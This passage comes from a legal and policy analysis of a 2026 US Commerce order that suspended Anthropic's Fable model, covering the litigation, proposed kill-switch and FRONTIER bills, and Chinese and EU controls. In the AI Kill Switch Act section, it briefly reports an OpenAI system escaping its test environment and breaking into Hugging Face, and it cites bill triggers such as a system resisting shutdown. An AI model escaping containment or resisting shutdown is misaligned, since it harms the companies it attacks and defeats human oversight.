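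Other developers also have to consider how the department might treat them. OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to its competitor, though it cites no evidence of how this affected the deal. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern is well founded because any AI company can change its next model, and many limit how customers may use it. If the ruling stands, a developer that argues with the department over those limits could lose its other defence customers as well as the contract.

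## Challenging a directive in court and in Congress

Anthropic sued over its supply-chain designation within days, but negotiated over the June export order instead. A customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued over that order on 23 June 2026. Commerce lifted the order a week later and Legion dropped its case, so the courts have not decided whether Commerce had the power it claimed. Members of Congress have since proposed replacing that power with one written for AI models.

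### Who can sue

A federal court hears a case only if the challenger has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court order could remedy.

A developer that receives a directive easily meets this test, because officials have told it to stop serving customers and threatened it with penalties. But it has the most to lose by suing. Commerce decides on its licences and can lift the order at any time, so the developer may be able to offer its model again sooner by cooperating. When Legion sued, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*.

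To have standing, a customer must show that the government's order to the developer caused its loss. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that bound only carmakers, because fewer petrol cars would predictably mean lower fuel sales. A customer with foreign staff has a good case for standing, since the June order required Anthropic to cut those people off. If a customer's staff are all American, the government could argue that the order never covered them and that Anthropic chose to shut down completely. The customer could reply that Lutnick reportedly told Amodei a shutdown was the goal.

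Foreign employees lost access because of their nationality, so they also have a clear injury. Their constitutional rights depend on where they are. The Constitution protects a German researcher in Boston, but in a 2020 case about foreign aid groups, the Supreme Court held that foreign citizens abroad have no constitutional rights. A Canadian engineer in Toronto would have to rely on the export statute or on an American employer's claims. An employee whose visa depends on the government may also be reluctant to sue it.

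A request, such as the one to OpenAI, would be harder to challenge in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court held that the users lacked standing, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. A company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have a similar problem, because OpenAI has called its participation voluntary.

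### What ECRA takes away

Businesses usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, as Anthropic did in California. The Act allows a court to set aside a decision if officials had too little evidence, gave poor reasons or skipped a required step.

Section 4821 of title 50 exempts officials' actions under ECRA from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its chapter on judicial review. This rules out some of the most natural objections to the June letter. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Both points suggest the decision was poorly reasoned, but a court cannot overturn an export order for poor reasoning alone. The exemption does not cover the Freedom of Information Act, so a challenger can still sue for records.

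BIS regulations allow an appeal to its under secretary within 45 days, but the order normally stays in force during the appeal. Anthropic's appeal would have gone to Jeffrey Kessler, who would have had to decide whether Lutnick, his superior, had made a mistake. A company could also disobey the letter and argue in a penalty case that the letter was invalid, but few executives would risk 20 years in prison to do so.

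A challenger can still claim that officials exceeded their statutory power or violated the Constitution. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring such claims even though Congress had given the agency's director almost complete discretion over dismissals.

### Action beyond statutory power

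Courts were stopping officials from exceeding their powers long before Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946. A claim that an official has exceeded those powers is called an ultra vires ("beyond the powers") claim. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the D.C. Circuit heard one against the Commerce Department even though the export statute of the time called the department's decision final and unreviewable. A Commerce official had reversed an administrative judge's ruling for an exporter without having the power to do so.

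The test for ultra vires review is now very demanding. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit considered ECRA in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, in which a Chinese textile company challenged export restrictions imposed over alleged forced labour. The company had to show a violation of a "clear and mandatory" statutory command, and it failed to do so. In 2025 the Supreme Court described ultra vires review as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

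Anthropic's best argument about the law, that API access is not an export under the present rules, might therefore lose in court. The argument is probably right, but Commerce can offer a contrary reading, and a judge might find that reading wrong without finding it plainly beyond the statute. The Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, but it based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply here. The argument would largely disappear if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act.

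A challenger would have a stronger argument under section 4817, the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited. The statute clearly requires public comment, saying that the process for identifying such technologies "shall" include it. Commerce could answer that it also relied on the risk of military-intelligence use. A BIS regulation limits that ground to "specific" exports, which fits poorly with a worldwide requirement, but courts are less willing to find an act ultra vires when an agency has broken only its own rule.

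### Due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking a person's property or liberty without due process of law. The closest precedent is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2014. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind farm projects near a naval training area in Oregon, and President Barack Obama, citing security concerns, ordered it to sell them. The court held that Ralls should first have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. It heard the claim even though Congress had barred review of the president's decision.

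A developer could argue that its model and customer contracts are property too. Lutnick's letter did not mention the jailbreak, so Anthropic could not have used the letter to prepare an answer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted a similar due-process claim in Anthropic's case against the Defense Department in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

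The government has two reasonable replies. The Supreme Court has long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, which may make a right to serve foreign customers weaker than ownership of a wind farm. Officials may also act before holding a hearing in a real emergency, if they offer one promptly afterwards. Commerce could argue that its talks with Anthropic served as that hearing, although the company did not get a neutral decision-maker.

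Even if the developer won, the court would probably order more procedure and would not necessarily let it serve its foreign customers again. After Ralls won, it received some evidence and a chance to respond, but it never got to carry out its original plan.

Customers have a weaker claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's certification, and residents who would have to move demanded a hearing. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one because the decision harmed them only indirectly. A company that loses access to a supplier's AI model is in much the same position.

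### Code, models and the First Amendment

The encryption cases of the 1990s gave programmers an argument against export licences, but the government changed its rules before the courts settled it. Daniel Bernstein won 2–1 before a Ninth Circuit panel in 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, that an applicant's appeal had no deadline, and that no court could review the result. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its controls on publicly available source code in January 2000, before the rehearing.

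Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it accepted that the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial reason and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the trial court because the export rules had changed.

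Both men wanted to publish code that other people could read. Almost nobody learns anything by reading a model's weights, and Anthropic did not want to publish them. A better speech argument concerns the prompts users write and the answers they read. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political mail, and an American customer might claim a similar right to receive a model's answers.

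Courts have not settled whether those answers are speech. In a 2025 case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared" at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Even if such output is speech, Commerce could argue it objected to Fable's ability to break into computers, not to any opinion. The Supreme Court accepted a comparable security argument when it upheld the TikTok law in January 2025. But Congress had debated that law and written down its terms, while Lutnick gave Anthropic no standard to meet.

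The lack of a standard is the strongest free speech objection. If using a model involves speech, a requirement to get a licence first is a prior restraint. Courts have demanded strict safeguards for prior restraints since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, and a court must be able to review the decision promptly. The June letter applied "until further notice", with a presumption of denial and very little judicial review. This argument would help a challenger get a better procedure, but it would not stop Congress from restricting a dangerous model through a well-designed law.

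### What a court could do in time

A challenger who cannot wait for a full ruling asks for a preliminary injunction. The judge considers who is likely to win, whether the challenger will suffer harm that a later ruling cannot repair, and whether an injunction would serve the public interest.

Courts in Washington usually treat lost revenue as irreparable harm only if it threatens the survival of the business. This probably explains why Legion called its harm "existential". A small company built on one model can make that claim more credibly than Anthropic, which was still selling its other models.

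Judges are also wary of being wrong about national security. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company that had posted files for 3D-printing a pistol, to take them down while officials decided whether arms-export rules applied. The company complied, then sued in 2015. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit voted 2–1 to deny a preliminary injunction, without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that files released online could never be recalled, while the company's loss would be temporary. A court has less reason for such caution when a closed model is offered through an API, because the provider can shut off access if the government wins.

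Timing is a bigger obstacle. The Fable suspension lasted 18 days, but under the Washington district court's rules, even an urgent hearing on a preliminary injunction can come as late as 21 days after the request. The government has seven days to oppose the request. A temporary restraining order can come within a day or two, but it requires a judge to overrule officials on security after a very quick look at the evidence.

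A successful challenge might help only the plaintiffs. Courts usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act to cancel an agency's action for everyone, but section 4821 excludes that act. A challenger would normally seek an injunction instead, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court limited injunctions to what the plaintiffs need. Anthropic might have had to restore Fable for Legion's staff while keeping it from other companies' foreign employees.

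A customer is also unlikely to recover its losses from the government. During the First World War, officials requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for a year, and a buyer lost a valuable contract as a result. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the buyer nothing because it had frustrated the contract but had not taken it.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

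Legion is based in San Jose and makes tools that help lawyers draft court documents and manage cases. It filed its complaint in the federal district court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion's software team included Canadians working from Canada. The order therefore affected this American company directly, because even if Anthropic could have checked nationality, it would have had to cut off part of Legion's team.

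The complaint described Fable 5 as "integral" to building and running Legion's platform and said that the company had a contractual right to use it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists three statutes that Legion said the government had exceeded:

- **ECRA.** This was Legion's most promising claim, as long as it could identify a clear limit that Commerce had broken.
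- **IEEPA.** Commerce had not used this statute, but its exception for informational materials also limits section 4817, one of Lutnick's two grounds.
- **The Administrative Procedure Act.** Section 4821 probably ruled this out. Legion could have argued that an order outside ECRA is not an ECRA function and so gets no exemption, but to win that argument it would first have had to prove that the order was outside ECRA.

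Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction while the case continued. It named Lutnick among the defendants. This matters because the government is generally immune from suit unless it consents, but a court can still order an official to stop exceeding their legal authority.

Press accounts differ on what Legion had lost by then. TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* says part of Legion's team was cut off even after Anthropic restored Fable 5 with limits based on nationality. The Next Web wrote on 24 June that both models were still offline, which is more likely to be correct because it fits Anthropic's own date of 1 July for Fable's return. If TechSpot were right, Legion's injury would have come entirely from the order's treatment of foreigners, and the government could not have blamed it on Anthropic's decision to shut out all users.

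Commerce withdrew the controls seven days after Legion sued. By 31 July Legion had dropped the case, apparently before a judge ruled on any of its arguments. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

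### Whether lifting the order ends the case

A court normally dismisses a case as moot once it can no longer give the challenger anything useful. An injunction against an order that no longer exists seems useless, but Legion could have tried two exceptions to this rule.

First, a defendant cannot always end a lawsuit by stopping the conduct being challenged. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken an American off its No Fly List and said it would not put him back based on what it then knew. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the government had not shown that it would not list him again for similar reasons. Commerce's position in July was weaker than the FBI's because Commerce had expressly kept the right to reimpose controls on Fable and Mythos.

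Courts may also hear a dispute that is likely to recur and always ends too soon for them to decide it. Eighteen days is clearly too short for a court to reach a decision. Legion would have had to show that it, not just some other customer, could reasonably expect to lose access again. That expectation was plausible while Legion used Fable and employed Canadians.

So Legion probably could have continued its case, but it had its model back and little to gain from paying lawyers to argue about what happened in June. Bernstein continued his case after the encryption rules changed. In 2003, more than eight years after he sued, the judge dismissed it because the government had said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against his research. Defense Distributed settled in 2018, when the State Department agreed to allow publication, and several states then sued to block the settlement.

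The government can impose a legally doubtful order for a few weeks, obtain concessions and withdraw the order before a judge rules. Officials may not be trying to avoid a ruling, since they have good reason to lift an order once a developer fixes the problem. Either way, the next developer gets no guidance from a court on whether a similar order would be lawful.

### The letter of 18 June

Members of Congress began asking about the order before Legion sued. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin asked twelve questions.

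The members first wanted to know every legal power Commerce had relied on, whether it had followed the public comment procedure in section 4817, what facts showed a military-intelligence risk, and who had tested the models. They then asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem. Four questions were about how the restrictions could end and who would decide. Finally, the members asked whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters, and whether Commerce planned a general rule.

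They requested answers by 26 June and offered a classified meeting if necessary. Individual members cannot compel a department to reply; that normally takes a committee subpoena. Kessler's testimony in July touched on two of their subjects, interagency review and testing. The question about other models matters most to the rest of the industry, because developers cannot tell whether they are at risk without knowing what made Fable different.

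Three of the four signers later sponsored bills that would create a clearer power. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Lieu's office argued for his bill by saying that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

### Proposals for a standing power

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover development, a company's internal use and public release. It would apply to any developer, whatever its revenue, that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

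On the same day, Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran announced a bill that would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the draft Lieu posted, would also require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. It covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

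| | June letter, under present law | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Risk of military-intelligence use, or an identified emerging technology | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | An incident that has already happened, such as a system resisting shutdown, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
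| **Evidence** | Commerce need not show any to the developer | A preliminary basis at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons | A determination after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| **Notice** | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent | None required in advance |
| **Duration** | Until Commerce withdraws it | 45 days at most, then renewable periods of 90 days | No end date |
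| **Court review** | Ultra vires and constitutional claims | Almost none for the first order, then the Washington district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| **Disclosure** | None required | To Congress within three days, with final orders and rescissions published, subject to redactions | Report to Congress, and notice to users where practicable |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $10 million per violation per day, and for wilful violations $1 million and 10 years in prison | $20 million a day for disobeying an order, $2 million a day for other violations |

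The FRONTIER Act would give a developer much more than Anthropic received in June. The Secretary would have to describe the source of the risk, state what would end the order and name any fix that would help. The developer could request a hearing within ten days and see everything the Secretary had relied on. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

The weak point is the first 45 days, a period long enough to have covered the whole Fable suspension. No court could review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A developer that accepted that the law was constitutional but believed the Secretary was punishing it for criticising the president might be unable to challenge the order in court during that time. Judges might read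 the exception more broadly to avoid that result, but the sponsors could easily write the broader exception into the text.

Commerce might not have met the bill's trigger in June. It would have had to find that Fable could materially contribute to a disaster by giving "not publicly available" help with a cyber weapon. Anthropic would have pointed to GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. Commerce could have replied that the bill's separate exclusion for public information covers only information available from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

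The AI Kill Switch Act fits the June case even less well. It applies only after an incident has occurred outside structured testing, and in June Amazon's researchers had found a weakness but nobody had reported any damage. Lieu's office says the bill also responds to the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an OpenAI system that had escaped its testing environment. OpenAI could argue that this happened during a test, and the government would answer that the test ended when the system attacked another company. The sponsors could remove the doubt by expressly covering escapes.

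A developer would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to answer. If it did not answer in that time, the request would count as refused. The developer could go to court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the order would stay in force until it was lifted.

#### Amodei's outline

Anthropic had already proposed in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, that the government be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed" powers.

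On 30 November Amodei went further and set out five principles for legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the essay followed one in September in which Amodei had asked for a slowdown.

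Amodei's proposal would let officials act earlier than the two bills would. Officials could use the FRONTIER Act against training only if the risk were imminent, and the AI Kill Switch Act only after an incident. Amodei wants routine assessments that could stop a dangerous model before anyone builds it. This would prevent more harm if the assessments are accurate, but officials would be judging abilities that a model does not yet have.

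### Objections to a standing power

A president could use such a power against a company he dislikes. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security without Senate confirmation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that the office would also have no appropriated budget. It adds that a recent Supreme Court decision ended removal protections for agency officials, so Congress could not easily make the office independent.

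Supporters can answer that presidents already have a power with fewer limits, as the June letter showed. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text expressly applies this rule to the president. An action that broke the rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

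This reply is only partly convincing, because the limit depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, not catastrophe. Another Secretary could do the same and argue that the export laws still applied, and the developer would have to prove the real reason in court. Congress could prevent this by making section 8 the only way to restrict a frontier model's release on any security ground, but officials would then lose export controls they may need against foreign armies.

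#### Capture by large firms

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern is that leading companies want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, or want officials to act on their complaints about rivals. The second concern is realistic because Amazon, which played a part in the June order, sells AI models as well as investing in Anthropic.

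Both bills exempt most small companies. Developers that train below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold have no obligations under it, and the Canary Institute estimates in its commentary that only about five companies would need the most expensive form of outside assessment. Anthropic has also accepted some burden itself by postponing training of its next model until January, a delay Amodei called "very substantial", and moving more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A waiting period would probably burden the leading developers most.

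There is a better case for capture in Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on developers in safety transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois already have such laws. The Canary Institute warns in its commentary that if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban on state laws might survive, leaving developers with neither federal nor state duties. It suggests adding one sentence to tie the ban to the federal duties.

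#### Harm to defenders and customers

A shutdown also takes a model away from people who use it for protection, as happened to security teams in June. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concern that shutdown orders could disrupt businesses that depend on a model.

Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports Lieu's bill, replies that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," meaning that customers will trust AI with more important work if someone can stop it. This argument is more reassuring to a customer worried about its own AI agents than to a hospital that loses access to its model because of someone else's jailbreak.

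The bills deal with this mainly by allowing partial measures. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary block particular users, purposes or channels and leave the rest of the service running. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials writing the shutdown rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and would let them require a way to move customers to an earlier version. Neither bill requires officials to choose the narrowest order that would work, although Lieu's requires a proportionate one. Customers would not get a hearing under either bill, so a company like Legion would still depend on the developer to object.

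Officials might also fail to act when they should. The FRONTIER Act would require only the outside assessors of the largest developers to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary. They would have 72 hours to do so, and the Secretary could ignore the referral. The Canary Institute's commentary also criticises the Act's lack of investigative powers. Lieu's bill is stronger here because Homeland Security could issue subpoenas and inspect a company's sites.

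### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, had been pushing for a committee vote that month and, after the Hugging Face break-in, for new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

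PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists Lieu's bill as H.R. 9917 and showed it in committee at the end of August.

By mid-September Congress was debating AI rules but expected no vote on them soon (St. George, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until members had passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. On 30 November, Amodei was still asking Congress for rules. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

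## How China, the European Union and the United Kingdom do it

The FRONTIER Act would let US officials order a developer to stop offering a model at home as well as abroad. The European Commission has had a similar power since 2 August 2026, and Chinese regulators can suspend AI services offered to the public in China. British ministers have strong powers over exports and takeovers, but Parliament did not write these powers with model releases in mind. Authorities in all three places can also privately tell a company that it needs an export licence, as BIS did with Anthropic.

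### China

China's Ministry of Commerce controls technology exports, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, controls the AI services that companies offer to the Chinese public.

#### The Export Control Law

China's Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use goods, technology and services. Supplying a controlled item to a foreign person or organisation counts as an export even if the item stays in China, so employing a foreign engineer at a laboratory in Hangzhou could raise the same problem as employing one in San Francisco.

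Officials usually control an item by putting it on a list. Under Article 9, they can also impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years, but they must announce those controls.

Article 12 is the closest Chinese equivalent of the is-informed letter. A company must apply for a licence to export an unlisted item if the authorities notify it that the item may endanger national security and interests, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or serve terrorism. "National security and interests" is much wider than the military-intelligence ground that Commerce used against Anthropic. The article also covers services, so officials could apply it to API access without showing that the customer receives any technology. Officials do not have to publish these notices, and none about an AI model has become public.

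#### The technology catalogue

A separate catalogue, issued under the Foreign Trade Law, lists technologies that companies may not export and others that they need a licence to export. The Shanghai government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) dates the first edition to 2001 and earlier revisions to 2008, 2020 and 2023. The ministry has 30 working days to decide whether a company may negotiate the export of a restricted technology, and another 15 to approve the signed contract.

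The catalogue has covered some AI technologies since August 2020, when the ministry added speech and interface technologies and personalised recommendation. The Trump administration was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, and the change meant ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to sell the app's recommendation algorithm. The July 2025 revision mainly added battery manufacturing, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University.

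On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies and took comments until 15 November. Only a temporary duty to register exports took effect on 16 October, though some headlines, such as Chan's (2026) *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, made the whole list sound final.

The ministry's spokesperson explained the draft in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers carried by CCTV News (央视新闻), the state broadcaster's news service. More detail is in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the same broadcaster.

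| Treatment in the draft | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Export banned | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, models trained on "core data", and agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Licence required | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, models trained on "important data", agents above a set performance, and installing a restricted model on servers abroad |
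| Automatic licence | Publishing AI technology as open source, joint research using foreign resources, and some lower-risk installations, such as on the company's own cloud abroad |
| Outside the controls | Use of a restricted model through an API, app or website, lightweight versions on a user's device, and technology that is already public |

"Core data" and "important data" are the two most sensitive classes under China's Data Security Law. The draft also uses numerical thresholds. Yuyuan Tantian's examples are more than 10^26 computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters (individual weights), and abilities among the world's top ten. The computing threshold matches the one in the rescinded US entry for model weights.

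American lawyers are still arguing about whether a foreign customer's use of a model through an API counts as an export. The spokesperson said that under China's draft it does not, because the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and API use does not move it. This position is clearer than anything in the EAR, but it explains a draft that is not yet law. It also covers only models in the restricted class. The spokesperson did not say whether a company could offer API access to something in the banned class, such as a system for generating malicious code.

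#### Registration before export

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership. It must state on the form who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. But the ministry can require registration in other cases "by notice or other means", which gives officials a way to contact a single developer before an export.

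Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked source that was trying to reassure the industry, reported that by 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. Foreign customers had been using DeepSeek's services long before this, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, says the two companies were cleared, but the ministry's announcement mentions no approval step, so registration may have amounted to filling in a form.

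Registration gives the ministry a chance to intervene before a company publishes a model's weights. BIS has no routine equivalent.

#### Filing before a public launch

The CAC's power over releases comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The filing rules give providers ten working days after launch to file, but in practice the CAC expects providers of large public chatbots to complete the process before launch.

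The company applies to the CAC's provincial office and submits its assessment, information on its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials test the model themselves before the national office adds it to a public list, which had 346 services at the end of March 2025. An app that only calls another company's filed model goes through a simpler local registration.

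In practice, this filing is closer to a licence, because a company whose application stalls cannot safely launch. The tests are mostly about content, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. Guidance from 2024 expects a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, on subjects such as subversion and discrimination.

The CAC can warn a provider that breaks the rules, order it to correct the problem and, if the case is serious or the provider refuses, order it to suspend the service. The Measures expressly cover services provided through an API, but not models offered only abroad. A Chinese developer that sells API access only to foreign customers would therefore need neither a CAC filing nor, under the draft catalogue, an export licence, unless the authorities sent it an Article 12 notice.

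#### Informal instructions

Chinese officials have also given AI companies instructions without publishing an order. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in January 2026 that officials had called in technology companies and told them not to buy Nvidia's H200 unless necessary.

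These reports rely mostly on unnamed sources and concern staff and chips, not the release of a model. The closest example of the government delaying a release is indirect. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems with those chips had delayed the model. Officials apparently wanted DeepSeek to depend less on American hardware, and there is no evidence that they wanted the model held back. Still, the reports suggest that a Chinese developer might obey a phone call about a release as readily as a formal order.

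### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to act against the provider of a general-purpose AI model anywhere in the EU market. Member states still mainly control exports, and they license dual-use exports under a common regulation.

#### What the Commission can demand

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text of that article of the AI Act, the Commission may "request" three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

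- steps to comply with the Act's basic duties for model providers, such as documentation and a copyright policy
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

Unlike the White House's request to OpenAI, these requests are directives despite their wording. A provider that fails to carry out a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million.

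The power clearly covers API access. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the Act's definition of making a model available, which is supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. The Act's preamble lists APIs among the ways to put a model on the market. The Commission can therefore act against an American developer with no servers in Europe without having to decide whether anything has been exported.

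An order that covers a market is also easier to obey than one based on nationality, because the provider can block European internet addresses and billing accounts and keep serving the rest of the world.

#### What has to come first

The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, would ordinarily begin by asking for documents under Article 91, though Article 93 does not set out a compulsory sequence. If the documents were not enough, or if the Office suspected a systemic risk, it could evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation by sending the Office a formal alert. Draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission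 could access their models*.

The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic ended the June export controls in a similar way, but the Commission would have to adopt a formal decision, so the company could check what it had agreed to.

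It is unclear whether the Commission must evaluate a model before withdrawing it. The text requires an evaluation for measures that reduce a systemic risk but does not repeat that condition for withdrawal. Under a literal reading, the Commission would need more evidence to require a better filter than to take the model off the market. A court would probably avoid that result by requiring the Commission to show that milder measures were not enough, since EU law requires such decisions to be proportionate.

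Article 94 of the *EU AI Act* also gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, including the right to be heard. The Commission must normally give a provider at least ten working days to respond before it decides. In an urgent case on health, safety or other public-interest grounds, it may decide first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. The Commission must state the exact grounds for its decision and explain how the provider can challenge it. The provider normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and can also ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

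#### Whether the power is in force

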